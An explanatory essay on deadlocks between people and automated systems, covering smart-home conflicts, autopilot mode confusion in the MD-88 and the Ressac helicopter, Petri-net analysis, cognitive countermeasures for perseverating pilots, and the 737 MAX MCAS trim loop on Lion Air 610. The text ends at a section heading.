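# Deadlock in human-machine interaction: how stalled exchanges arise and how interface design can break them

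## What a deadlock between a person and a machine is

A human-machine deadlock is an exchange in which a person and an automated system keep blocking each other, and neither one's next move changes the situation. The word became prominent in computer science in the 1970s as a term for programs that block each other inside one computer. Researchers in aviation and robotics have since studied a similar problem between people and machines.

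A deadlock can happen in an everyday setting such as a smart home. Someone comes home on a summer afternoon, the blinds go up, the air conditioning starts, and the person switches on the lights. The house follows an energy-saving rule and switches them off. The person switches them on again, and the house switches them off again. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) placed volunteers in roughly this situation in a simulated house. They call a single clash of this kind an "interaction conflict", in which the automation does something that contradicts what a person has just explicitly done or asked for.

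A person and a machine are in conflict when their actions push a shared situation towards different outcomes, and the conflict becomes a deadlock only if it persists without progress. If a wrongly set timer turns the lights off once, and they stay on after the occupant presses the switch, that is an error. If the house displays a message about the electricity bill but leaves the lights alone, there is a disagreement, but the occupant can carry on with the evening. If the house turns the lights off again after each press of the switch, the deadlock begins at roughly the third press, when the occupant has made no progress since the first.

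The flickering lights are a case of mutual cancelling, in which each side undoes the other's action. Deadlock can also be mutual waiting, in which each side does nothing until the other acts. For example, the house might keep the lights off until the occupant answers a question on a wall panel, while the annoyed occupant refuses to answer anything until the lights are on. Computer scientists usually reserve the word "deadlock" for waiting and call the kind in which both sides keep acting "livelock". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) illustrates livelock with two warehouse machines that head for the same shelf, both retreat to avoid a collision, and then both try again.

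Both forms also follow from a scheme for robots and their operators in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012), which grades the authority one party has over a resource. A party with only access can use the resource but cannot take it from the other. A party with pre-emption can take it at any time, and a party with a control guarantee can keep the other from taking it back. If both parties have only access, each must wait for the other to let go, and if both can pre-empt, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais describe the first situation as cooperation and do not count it as a potential conflict, which seems too favorable when neither party lets go. The control guarantee corresponds to overriding, where one side's action takes effect whatever the other does, as when an automated house controls the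 lights and the occupant's switch has no effect.

### Four conditions from computing

In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani set out four conditions that together produce a deadlock among computer tasks. They illustrate this with traffic around a square, where every car needs the space the car in front occupies and no car can give up its own space first. The table applies the conditions to both versions of the smart home.

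| Condition | The house keeps the lights off until the occupant answers | The lights go on and off |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one party can use the resource at a time | The lights obey one controller at a time | The lights cannot be on and off at once |
| Hold and wait: each party keeps what it has while waiting for more | The house keeps the lights, the occupant keeps back the answer | Holds only loosely, since neither side keeps the lights for long |
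| No preemption: nobody can take a resource by force | The occupant cannot work the lights, and the house cannot extract an answer | Fails, since each side takes the lights from the other every time |
| Circular wait: each party needs something that the next one holds | The house needs the answer, the occupant needs the lights | Holds loosely, since each side succeeds only if the other stops |

A true deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer can prevent one by ensuring that at least one condition never holds. Coffman and colleagues list several ways to do this. A task can request everything it needs at the start, release what it holds whenever the system refuses a further request, or request resources only in a fixed order. The first two apply quite well to human-machine interaction. If the house had to get its answer before it took control of the lights, it would hold nothing while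 it waited, and the occupant would have no reason to hold out. If it released the lights whenever an answer failed to come, the wait would end.

The problem is in the third row of the table, because pre-emption cures mutual waiting but also makes mutual cancelling possible. Suppose a designer notices that the occupant cannot get the lights back on, and adds a manual switch without changing the energy rule. The occupant no longer has to wait, but the lights now flicker as the occupant turns them on and the rule turns them off. The 1971 conditions therefore describe waiting well but only partly account for cancelling.

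They also assume participants that don't behave like people. The simplest recovery that Coffman and colleagues describe is to abort the deadlocked tasks, one after another if need be, until the rest can move, and an algorithm can pick the tasks whose loss matters least. An aborted program may lose its work, but it behaves the same way next time. An occupant gets tired and stops reading the panel, or learns after a few evenings that the panel accepts any answer and starts entering false ones. Or the occupant buys a plug-in lamp, or goes and sits in another room. Leaving the room breaks the circular wait at once, which a task waiting inside a computer has no equivalent way to do.

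When the occupant and the software in the house deadlock, there is also no separate system to detect it. An operating system can detect a deadlock among tasks because it is not one of them and it records which resources each task holds and which it is waiting for. The software in the house is one of the deadlocked parties, and its record of the occupant consists of button presses. Tessier and Dehais make a related point about operators and robots, which is that designers can hardly control the operator and have no model of how the operator decides.

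### Where the conflict comes from

The four conditions explain why a loop holds once it has formed, but not why the two parties were acting against each other in the first place. A classification from aviation research is more useful for that. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais define a conflict as the execution of incoherent actions, where one action tends to take the whole system to one state and another tends to take it to a different state. They trace such conflicts to three sources and illustrate each with two agents, each of which may be a pilot or an autopilot, controlling one aircraft.

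Logical conflicts come from incompatible goals. For example, an aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent's goal is 6,000 feet while the other's is 2,000. Both agents have the facts right, so more information won't resolve the conflict, and someone has to accept a trade-off.

In a physical conflict, the agents' goals are independent but depend on the same limited resource. For example, one agent might control an aircraft's climb while another steers it through a turn. The engines may not have enough thrust for both the climb rate and the turn rate required, so the agents need a rule for sharing it.

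Knowledge conflicts are unusual because the parties agree on the goal but disagree about the current state. For example, two agents may both aim for 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. The first descends while the second climbs, and each has good reason, given its own estimate, to treat the other as faulty.

The lights in an automated house might go off for any of three reasons: the house has an energy target that the occupant does not share, the oven is on and the house must stay under a limit on total power, or the motion sensor has missed a person who is sitting still and reading. The remedy depends on the cause, since an apology from the wall panel would not change the power limit and a stricter energy budget would not help the sensor detect the reader. The occupant sees only that the room is dark again and will probably guess the first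 cause, which makes the house seem stubborn.

Tessier and Dehais report two experiments in which a difference in information kept person and machine working against each other. An operator steered a ground robot by remote control to identify a target. While the operator was busy with the video, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and the robot's safety procedure began driving it back to base. Three indicators on the screen showed the change. Nine of the 13 operators missed them, as eye tracking confirmed, and kept trying to identify the target while the safety procedure kept steering the robot toward base. The researchers call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunneling" and link it to perseveration, people's tendency in a conflict to put ever more effort into the one goal that has met resistance.

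In the second experiment, with 11 people, the team replaced the video picture for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base, rather than adding a louder alarm. Nine of the 11 handed control back immediately. The other two said they had understood the message but judged that there was enough time left to finish. The groups were small, and a staged battery failure is a simple case because one message can supply the one missing fact. The two who carried on are perhaps more instructive than the nine who didn't, because the message gave them the missing information but left a conflict over how much risk to take, which no message of that kind could settle.

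Outside the laboratory, the sources of deadlock combine. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes pilot and autopilot as two agents that share one resource, the guidance of the flight, but rely on different sensors, logic and knowledge. In one pattern it models, the autopilot cancels a pilot's action without the pilot knowing.

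### Useful conflicts and poor endings

In a 2022 paper, "Social Robots in Constructive Conflicts", Miller, Sawyer, Intriligator and Bland argued against designing out conflict wherever possible. In their view, conflict can be a way of communicating. If it plays out well, it can pass on information, bring a person's trust into line with what the machine can do, and give both sides a shared understanding of the situation. Tufts University's *Learning from human-robot conflict* adds that, according to the researchers, most such trouble starts from a mismatch between what a robot can do and what its user expects. For example, someone picks the toaster setting that ought to give golden-brown toast, and the toast comes out burnt even though the toaster followed the setting correctly.

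The burnt slice of toast is useful because the owner turns the dial down next time. Similarly, the first time the lights go off on someone who is reading, that person may learn that the sensor misses people who sit still, and the software could record that the room was occupied. Both sides learn less from a second identical round, and nothing by the fifth. This suggests a rough test, though Miller and his colleagues do not put it this way: a conflict has stopped being constructive when neither side has learned anything new from the latest round.

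Their case relies on an analogy with human relationships, in which some friction helps. The analogy is obviously weaker when the machine has little capacity to adapt. A toaster, for example, learns nothing from burning a slice of bread. The person then has to do all the learning, and "constructive conflict" could become a euphemism for making users put up with bad design. The researchers answer that designers should build in ways of resolving conflict, so that the machine can adapt and compromise too.

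They want to avoid two coercive endings that they see as common. In one, the machine forces the person to accept what it offers. The experiment by Halvachi and colleagues gives some idea of the consequences. They gathered 324 responses online and kept 128 for analysis after cleaning the data. Trust was about a third of a standard deviation lower in houses with many conflicts than in houses with few, and acceptance was lower too. When there were many conflicts, people trusted a house that acted entirely on its own less than one that only obeyed commands. Trust in a house that asked for confirmation before acting did not differ significantly from trust in the one that only obeyed. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that a system should give the user more control when conflict is likely. Their own data complicate this advice, because the least trusted house took no action itself and only issued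 notices and suggestions, in some versions every 30 seconds. The participants were mostly young men, and they experienced the house only in a short simulation, so the results are weak evidence about a household after a year.

The other coercive ending is that the person switches the machine off. *Building automation and perceived control*, a five-month field study of motorised blinds in 40 Dutch offices, recorded 3,433 adjustments, of which users initiated 73.6%. In most of the offices the automatic mode was permanently off. Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues used field data of this kind in a simulation for *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* and found a significant effect on the building's heating and cooling energy. An office worker who switches off the automatic mode because the blinds move during meetings also loses automatic adjustment when the room is empty in August and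 the movement would bother nobody.

A third poor ending is constant yielding, in which the machine drops its own aim whenever a person pushes back. It is harder to notice because it produces no complaints. In the house it wastes some electricity and perhaps defeats the purpose of buying the system. The consequences would have been worse in the robot experiment, where nine of the 13 operators were steering without having noticed the battery warning. A robot that simply obeyed them might have stopped in the field with a flat battery. Tessier and Dehais complain that designers often treat the human operator as infallible, the one who will put things right when the machine cannot. Yielding every time builds that assumption into the machine. The four-second message avoided this and still left the decision to the operators, since the two who wanted to carry on could do so. It was still slightly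 coercive, because it took away their picture for four seconds.

### Four questions to ask of any deadlock

The first step in understanding a deadlock is to identify what repeats, which may be a switch press, a refusal, a question or a silence. A right to take over could help or make matters worse, depending on whether both sides are acting or both are waiting.

Each side also lacks information. The occupant does not know about the power limit, and the software has no record of the person in the armchair. If supplying the missing fact would end the deadlock, the system needs a better display or sensor. Otherwise, the conflict over goals or resources is real, and someone has to settle it.

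Deadlocks also differ in who can leave and how easily. An occupant can move to another room, but a pilot in the air cannot leave, and neither can a machine with no way to hand the task to somebody else. Most of the harm from a long loop falls on the party that cannot leave.

The loop may end because of new information, a rule about who decides, a third person, or exhaustion. The lights stop flickering when the occupant gives up and goes to bed, but the energy rule and the sensor are unchanged, so the loop can start again the next evening.

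## Pilots and an autopilot that changed mode unseen

An autopilot can make some mode changes by itself while the pilots are busy with something else. If they miss the change, the aircraft's next move may make no sense to them. Aviation researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) attributes many such surprises to mode confusion, in which the operator acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another.

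Of the three sources of conflict, this one concerns knowledge, so the pilot and autopilot can work against each other even when they share a goal. Pizziol and colleagues used Petri nets to look for such conflicts in a design by formal analysis.

### How a Petri net works

A Petri net is a diagram in which arrows connect circles, called places, and bars, called transitions. Each place stands for a condition, such as "the lights are off", and a dot in it, called a token, means that the condition holds. Each transition stands for a change. It fires when its attached event, such as a button press, occurs while every place with an arrow leading to the transition has a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to.

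An arrow can also carry several tokens. Place p holds M(p) tokens, and a transition takes a(p) tokens from p and adds b(p) when it fires. The transition can fire only if M(p) ≥ a(p) for every place p. Afterwards, p holds M(p) − a(p) + b(p) tokens. The cases below need only one token per arrow.

In the house that keeps the lights off until the occupant answers a question on the wall panel, the transition "lights come back" needs tokens in "lights held" and "question on screen". It fires when the occupant answers, and it can still fire if that takes all evening. But if the question disappears after a minute and nothing in the software brings it back, "question on screen" stays empty. The transition is then dead, because no answer can ever fire it.

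Pizziol and colleagues treat any dead transition in the net as a deadlock, even if other transitions can still fire. This definition is looser than "a stalled exchange between a person and a machine", but a dead transition shows where such an exchange could begin.

### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

Air traffic controllers separate aircraft largely by assigning them altitudes that are usually at least 1,000 feet apart. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) gives the tolerance for holding an assigned altitude as 300 feet. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and researchers observed five cases in which an aircraft missed its altitude. Several teams have since analyzed one of the five, known as "kill the capture".

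If the autopilot's altitude capture is armed, the aircraft stops climbing at the altitude the pilot has dialed in; otherwise it keeps climbing. A separate setting, the pitch mode, controls how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. One pitch mode, which is easy to confuse with altitude capture because their names are nearly the same, levels the aircraft off smoothly at the target altitude. The autopilot selects this mode by itself near the target and disarms altitude capture as it does so, because the leveling-off mode will now stop the climb.

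The crew had broken off an approach, leveled at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000.

| What happened | Altitude capture | Pitch mode | Can reaching 5,000 feet trigger altitude hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain dials in 5,000 feet and a climb of 2,000 feet a minute | Armed | Vertical speed | Yes, through the armed capture |
| Passing 4,000 feet, the captain presses the airspeed button | Armed | Airspeed | Yes, through the armed capture |
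| Three seconds later the autopilot begins to level off | Disarmed | Leveling-off | Yes, through the leveling-off mode |
| A tenth of a second later the captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | Disarmed | Vertical speed | No |
| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Disarmed | Vertical speed | The event has no effect |

In the net, the event "target altitude" can lead to altitude hold by two routes, one requiring a token in "capture armed" and the other a token in "leveling-off mode". The autopilot had emptied "capture armed", and the captain then emptied "leveling-off mode". Either action alone would have been harmless, but together they blocked the autopilot's side of the net, and the aircraft kept climbing at the rate the captain had selected.

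"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, then pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. At 4,000 feet a minute, the aircraft would have exceeded the 300-foot tolerance in four and a half seconds. The captain's diagnosis was wrong, since the altitude capture had armed correctly and the autopilot had then disarmed it at the intended point.

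*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the event, adds that the captain wanted a less abrupt level-off and had looked at the mode display just before the autopilot changed mode. The new mode was about to level the aircraft off smoothly, but the captain switched it off while trying to do the same thing.

This conflict never became a deadlock because one button press ended it. But because the autopilot could no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet by itself, the captain had to notice the altitude and know which button to press.

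### Why repairs produce new surprises

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, analyzed the same event by comparing the autopilot with a pilot's probable mental model of it. In that model, an active capture stays active until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it, and changing the vertical speed affects only how the aircraft climbs. But changing the vertical speed at the wrong moment causes the actual autopilot to cancel the capture.

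Rushby gave both descriptions to a program that tries every possible sequence of events, and it found the MD-88 sequence in about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair other researchers had suggested, which keeps the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. The program found a new mismatch, in which pressing altitude hold canceled the capture. With that corrected, it found another, in which a second press of the capture button during the level-off disarmed the capture but the aircraft leveled off anyway. Rushby's last change made the autopilot ignore the capture button at that stage, and the mismatches disappeared. This change is overriding on a very small scale, and a pilot who pressed the button deliberately might find it surprising too.

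Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot who checks an indicator light before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the light prevented surprises. But in the model, reading the light and acting on it are a single step. The MD-88 cockpit already had an indicator that went blank when the capture disarmed, but the captain moved the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have read it.

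### The helicopter that skipped a waypoint

The other case that Pizziol and colleagues modeled happened by chance. In July 2011, a team from Onera, the French aerospace research organization, was testing the planning software of an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. The plan had three legs: to waypoint alpha, then to beta, then to gamma. Two pilots ran the flight, one at the ground control station and one in the field. A third, the safety pilot, could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the software had no information about the switch's position.

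It began to rain on the first leg. The safety pilot took over to land the helicopter and unintentionally flew it over alpha. The software registered the waypoint and moved on to the second leg. It also sent a message to the ground station, but the crew's procedure could receive the message only during automatic flight, so it was lost. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot returned the helicopter to automatic flight, and it headed for beta.

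The crew expected Ressac to resume the first leg. They mistook its behavior for a failure and began to panic. Nobody, including the dozen or so other team members present, worked out that it was following its plan.

In the net, the software's token is now on the second leg and the crew's is still on the first. A reader notices the mismatch at once, but a program can't recognize it from two circles with similar labels, and Pizziol and colleagues consider it hardly possible to list every such inconsistency in advance. But a program can find the dead transition, which is the crew's step from the first leg to the second. That step needs the message that the helicopter has reached alpha, and the software will not send it again.

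### Two remedies and an objection

The general model has two agents, A and B, who can both act on a device that should go from state 1 to state 2. Each agent has one token, which marks the device's state according to that agent. A shared transition needs both tokens on state 1 and moves both to state 2, so if it is the only transition, the agents always agree. A hidden transition moves A's token to state 2 but leaves B's on state 1. After that, the shared transition can no longer fire, because it needs both tokens on state 1.

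One remedy is to remove the hidden transition and allow only shared decisions. The Ressac software, for example, could have waited for the crew to agree before starting a new leg after a manual takeover. The other remedy is to let A act but have A inform B, which also moves B's token. The ground station could have announced at the handover that beta was next.

Shared decisions have a drawback that the small model does not include. If an autopilot needs consent before it levels off and the pilot is busy on the radio, each can end up waiting for the other while the aircraft climbs. Some changes also cannot wait for anyone's consent. Pizziol and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that an overspeed disconnects every existing autopilot, because no control program can fly an aircraft outside its permitted range of speeds.

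The remaining option is to inform the other agent, but Pizziol and colleagues, who propose this remedy, note that if B is a person, the message may be lost or misread. They represent this with a "pseudo-firing", after which B's token could be in one of several places: on the new state if B understood, on the old one if B noticed nothing, or on some third state if B misunderstood. The 2014 paper therefore distinguishes hidden transitions, which give no feedback, from unseen ones, whose feedback the pilot misses. The MD-88 display did change, so that transition was unseen, and a designer who checked only that every mode change had an indicator would have approved it.

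### Ten pilots and three predicted conflicts

To test the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several real ones. They searched its Petri net and found three transitions that were certain to lead to a deadlock in the net. They then led ten general aviation pilots into all three situations in a motion simulator. The pilots knew that abnormal situations would occur. They had taken a tutorial on the autopilot's logic and had practiced recovering from each problem during an hour of training.

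| Situation | What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveling off near maximum speed, with another aircraft above | Climbed, to prevent an overspeed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Brief overspeed just below the target altitude | Disconnected, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Descending near maximum speed | Leveled off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

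The counts are from the paper's results tables. In its text, the number who missed the first conflict is eight rather than seven, which makes little difference to the overall result.

The three conflicts look alike in the net but were very different for the pilots. In the climb towards the other aircraft, most were busy entering instructions from air traffic control and didn't notice the conflict. Everyone noticed when the autopilot disconnected, because they were close to their target altitude and already watching the altimeter. Even then, half took more than 18 seconds to stabilize the aircraft, although the remedy was to push one button. During the descent, nearly everyone saw that something was wrong, but only one pilot reported understanding why. The others thought the autopilot had failed.

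These results fit the distinction in Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* between surprises caused by a wrong mental model and those caused by missing information about the machine's state. Mauro argues that the two need different remedies. A more prominent signal might have helped the pilots who missed the climb. The pilots in the descent had the signal but no explanation for it, so Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying one, such as "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". They also recommend recurrent training and, where possible, redesigning the mode logic.

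The experiment is a fair test of whether the flagged transitions cause trouble. It provides little evidence about transitions the method did not flag, because the scenario included no comparable mode changes of that kind. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the model finds every conflict. They also note that light-aircraft pilots have less experience with automation than airline crews and that all the pilots encountered the conflicts in the same order.

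### Pilots who persist with a failing plan

An explanation on a screen helps only if the pilot looks at it, and a conflict can make that less likely. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which the conflict narrows the operator's attention, so the operator misses information, misjudges the situation, and is surprised again by the machine's next action. This can lead to perseveration, as with the operators who kept steering the robot toward its target.

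*GHOST* (Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron) describes an extreme case from a preliminary study with ten pilots in a flight simulator. One pilot was convinced that waypoint 5 was the refueling area, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When the fuel level did not rise, the pilot assumed that the aircraft had missed the waypoint and repeatedly flew back to it until the fuel ran out.

Ordinary alarms add information, which people in this state tend to miss. The researchers' "cognitive countermeasure" therefore replaces the display the person is staring at with a short message, as in the robot experiment. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* describes the project, Ghost, as an Airbus research program.

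In the main experiment, pilots tried to land at Francazal, near Toulouse, in fog or cloud that made a safe landing impossible. The right decision was to return to Blagnac airport. Seven pilots flew without countermeasures, and none turned back. Four crashed and three landed through a chance gap in the fog. Another 12 flew with countermeasures. Messages about the danger replaced their main navigation display for a few seconds, and the central display then showed an instruction to fly back. Nine of the 12 turned back.

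Pilots at first ignored the message, which read "Don't land", because they took it for a bug in the simulator, but "Fly back to Blagnac" worked at once. Of the three pilots who did not turn back, two said they had persisted on purpose to test the simulator. The third had circled five times before the countermeasure came, more than anyone else, and did not notice it. This case suggests that an intervention should come early in the loop, although one pilot is weak evidence.

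The ground robot with the staged battery failure is closer to a deadlock than the Francazal case, where the pilots were up against the weather, because the robot was acting too. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) explain in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* that any movement of the joystick gave the operator control, and that the robot set off for base again as soon as the operator let go. The nine operators who had missed the warning kept taking back control, so they and the robot repeatedly cancelled each other's actions, which the researchers call "oscillating" behavior. These operators' heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with 3 for the four who had noticed the warning.

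Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested the countermeasure on this loop with a control group. Eight of the 12 people without it kept trying to identify the target, while ten of the 11 who received it let the robot return to base. The screen went blank for one second, then the picture returned with the explanation over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still as the sequence began, so it and the operator briefly stopped undoing each other's actions.

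The control group got neither the blank screen nor the explanation, so we cannot tell from the decisions alone which of the two helped. But eye tracking showed that nine of the 11 looked away from the video during the blank second, before any text appeared, and five of those nine looked at the battery gauge. Blanking the picture therefore seems to have freed their attention, and the text then explained the robot's behavior.

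People set the timing in both experiments. At Francazal a hidden experimenter triggered the countermeasures, and in the robot study they came when the staged failure occurred. A working system would have to detect on its own that someone was stuck, and a mistake could blank an instrument the pilot needed. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay therefore call the method a last option, for serious hazards where ordinary alerts have failed.

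Later versions are gentler. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, review studies in which removing information for about a fifth of a second was enough, and one that used pulsing yellow chevrons to redirect attention. They propose that the system first show operators a measure of their own mental state, then suggest that they delegate some tasks, then change the display, and take over only if they respond to none of this. This leaves the decision with the operators for as long as possible, but the process still ends if they never respond. However, these steps take time, and the MD-88 captain had only seconds.

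The final step is for the machine to override the person. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this can be disastrous when the machine has the wrong information. Even a machine with good information may take over from the wrong person. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, had 18 students fight simulated fires with a robot that switched at random between manual and autonomous control. Their results suggest that more automation could help low scorers and hold back high scorers. When they tried to predict performance from heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls, their best average accuracy was 74%.

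## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots and software trimming against each other

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. For more than six of those minutes, software acting on a false sensor reading kept lowering the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the pilots kept raising it. In March 2019, another 157 people died when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed after the same software acted on the same kind of false reading.

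Both flights are cases of mutual cancelling. The MD-88 captain ended a conflict with one press of a button, but the Lion Air pilots used their trim switches at least 34 times, and each time the switches worked for only a few seconds.

### How the software moved the tail

A pilot controls the angle of an airliner's nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. An electric motor can also tilt the whole stabilizer. Pilots trim the aircraft by using thumb switches to tilt the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its angle with no force on the column. A scale in the 737 cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. If the trim is far off, the pilot has to hold the column against a heavy, constant force.

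The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with a small vane on each side of the forward fuselage.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose when the measured angle passed a threshold. MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, adds that Boeing needed the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could skip simulator training.

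MCAS used the reading from only one vane and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It stopped as soon as a pilot pressed the thumb switches. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS lowered the nose again. Boeing had assumed that the pilot would have fully restored the trim by then.

A pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose is to pull back on the column, but this did not stop MCAS. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutoff on the MAX while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back. Unlike the MAX's autopilot, MCAS did not disconnect if a pilot forced the column.

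### Twenty-six activations

On flight 610, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the stick shaker, a stall warning device, began vibrating the captain's column, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which deactivated MCAS. About two minutes later the crew retracted them again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and the pilots and MCAS began repeatedly trimming against each other.

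From then until the crash, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. The 26 exclude the first activation, which came before the captain extended the flaps again. Fortune (2018) reported within weeks of the crash that the trim system moved more than 30 times, but that figure counts trim movements, not MCAS activations.

MCAS activated about every 15 seconds. Each time, it lowered the nose for a few seconds until the captain felt the column grow heavy and pressed the thumb switch, which stopped MCAS. About five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again because the vane was still giving the same false reading.

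The pilots' corrections kept the loop going, because using the thumb switches reset MCAS. KNKT lists leaving the switches alone as one way the pilots could have stopped the repetition. They would then have had to hold the nose up against the trim MCAS had already applied. They had no reason to try this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training.

### How incomplete corrections add up

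A pilot could respond to every activation and still lose. KNKT gives the speed of MCAS as 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took about 9.3 seconds. The thumb switches were slower when the flaps were up. In one entry in the flight log, three seconds on the switch raised the trim by about 0.6 units, or 0.2 units a second. If MCAS runs for *d* seconds and the pilot then trims for *u* seconds, the trim changes in that round by

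0.2*u* − 0.27*d*

To undo an MCAS activation at these rates, the pilot has to trim for about a third longer than MCAS did, or 12.5 seconds for a full activation.

Suppose the trim is at 5.4 units and the pilot responds to each full activation by holding the trim switch for three seconds. The first round takes the trim down to 2.9 and back up to 3.5. The second begins five seconds later and takes it down to 1.0 and back up to 1.6. The third activation drives the stabilizer to its stop at 0, about 40 seconds after the first activation began.

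In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and the same three seconds would have cancelled each activation completely. Boeing raised the limit after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed.

The end of the flight resembled this example. For most of the loop, the captain had kept bringing the trim back above 5 units, sometimes holding the switch for as long as nine seconds. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table starts 12 seconds after that request, with the trim at 5.4.

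| Seconds | MCAS lowers the nose for | First officer trims up for | Trim recorded | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | Not given |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

The next activation began about a second before the recording stopped. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, while the certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands.

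The captain had not told the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed. KNKT could not determine why, but it raises the possibility that the captain did not realize he had trimmed so much. The first officer had been reading a checklist and was not watching the flight path. As a result, he took over the controls without adopting the captain's trimming habit, which had kept the aircraft in the air.

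### The crew that got out of the loop

The same aircraft had gone through the same loop the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta with different pilots. An engineer had told the captain of that flight that the vane had just been replaced. The captain worked out that the left-hand displays were wrong and gave control to the first officer, who soon found the column too heavy to hold back. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving.

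The captain, who was no longer flying, noticed that the trim moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. The captain treated this as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency for which the 737 already had a procedure, and set two switches that cut off power to the trim motor. By then, the software had activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The crew then trimmed with a hand wheel. When the captain later switched the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so the captain switched the motor off for the rest of the flight.

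Tessier and Dehais would call switching off the trim motor a control guarantee. Until then, the pilots and the software could each take control of the stabilizer from the other. With the motor off, neither could use it, and only the pilots could turn the trim wheel.

KNKT mentions several things that made this harder to see on flight 610. The captain was busy flying, and the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. After the crew reported a flight control problem, the controller gave them eight heading instructions. The noise of the stick shaker may have covered the sound of the trim wheel.

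The problem also did not look like a runaway stabilizer, which normally keeps moving, because MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and stayed off for five seconds. Each correction therefore seemed to work, which may be why the captain made so many.

Switching off the motor was not always enough, either. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the Ethiopian flight. By then the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened and to leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second activation, and the flight data are consistent with their having used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short electric trim inputs,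 so the motor probably had power again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again.

The cutout switches stop the loop but leave the stabilizer where it was last trimmed. The Denpasar crew used the switches while they could still control the aircraft and trim it by hand. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the crew on the Ethiopian flight confirmed that manual trim was not working.

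### What Boeing had assumed

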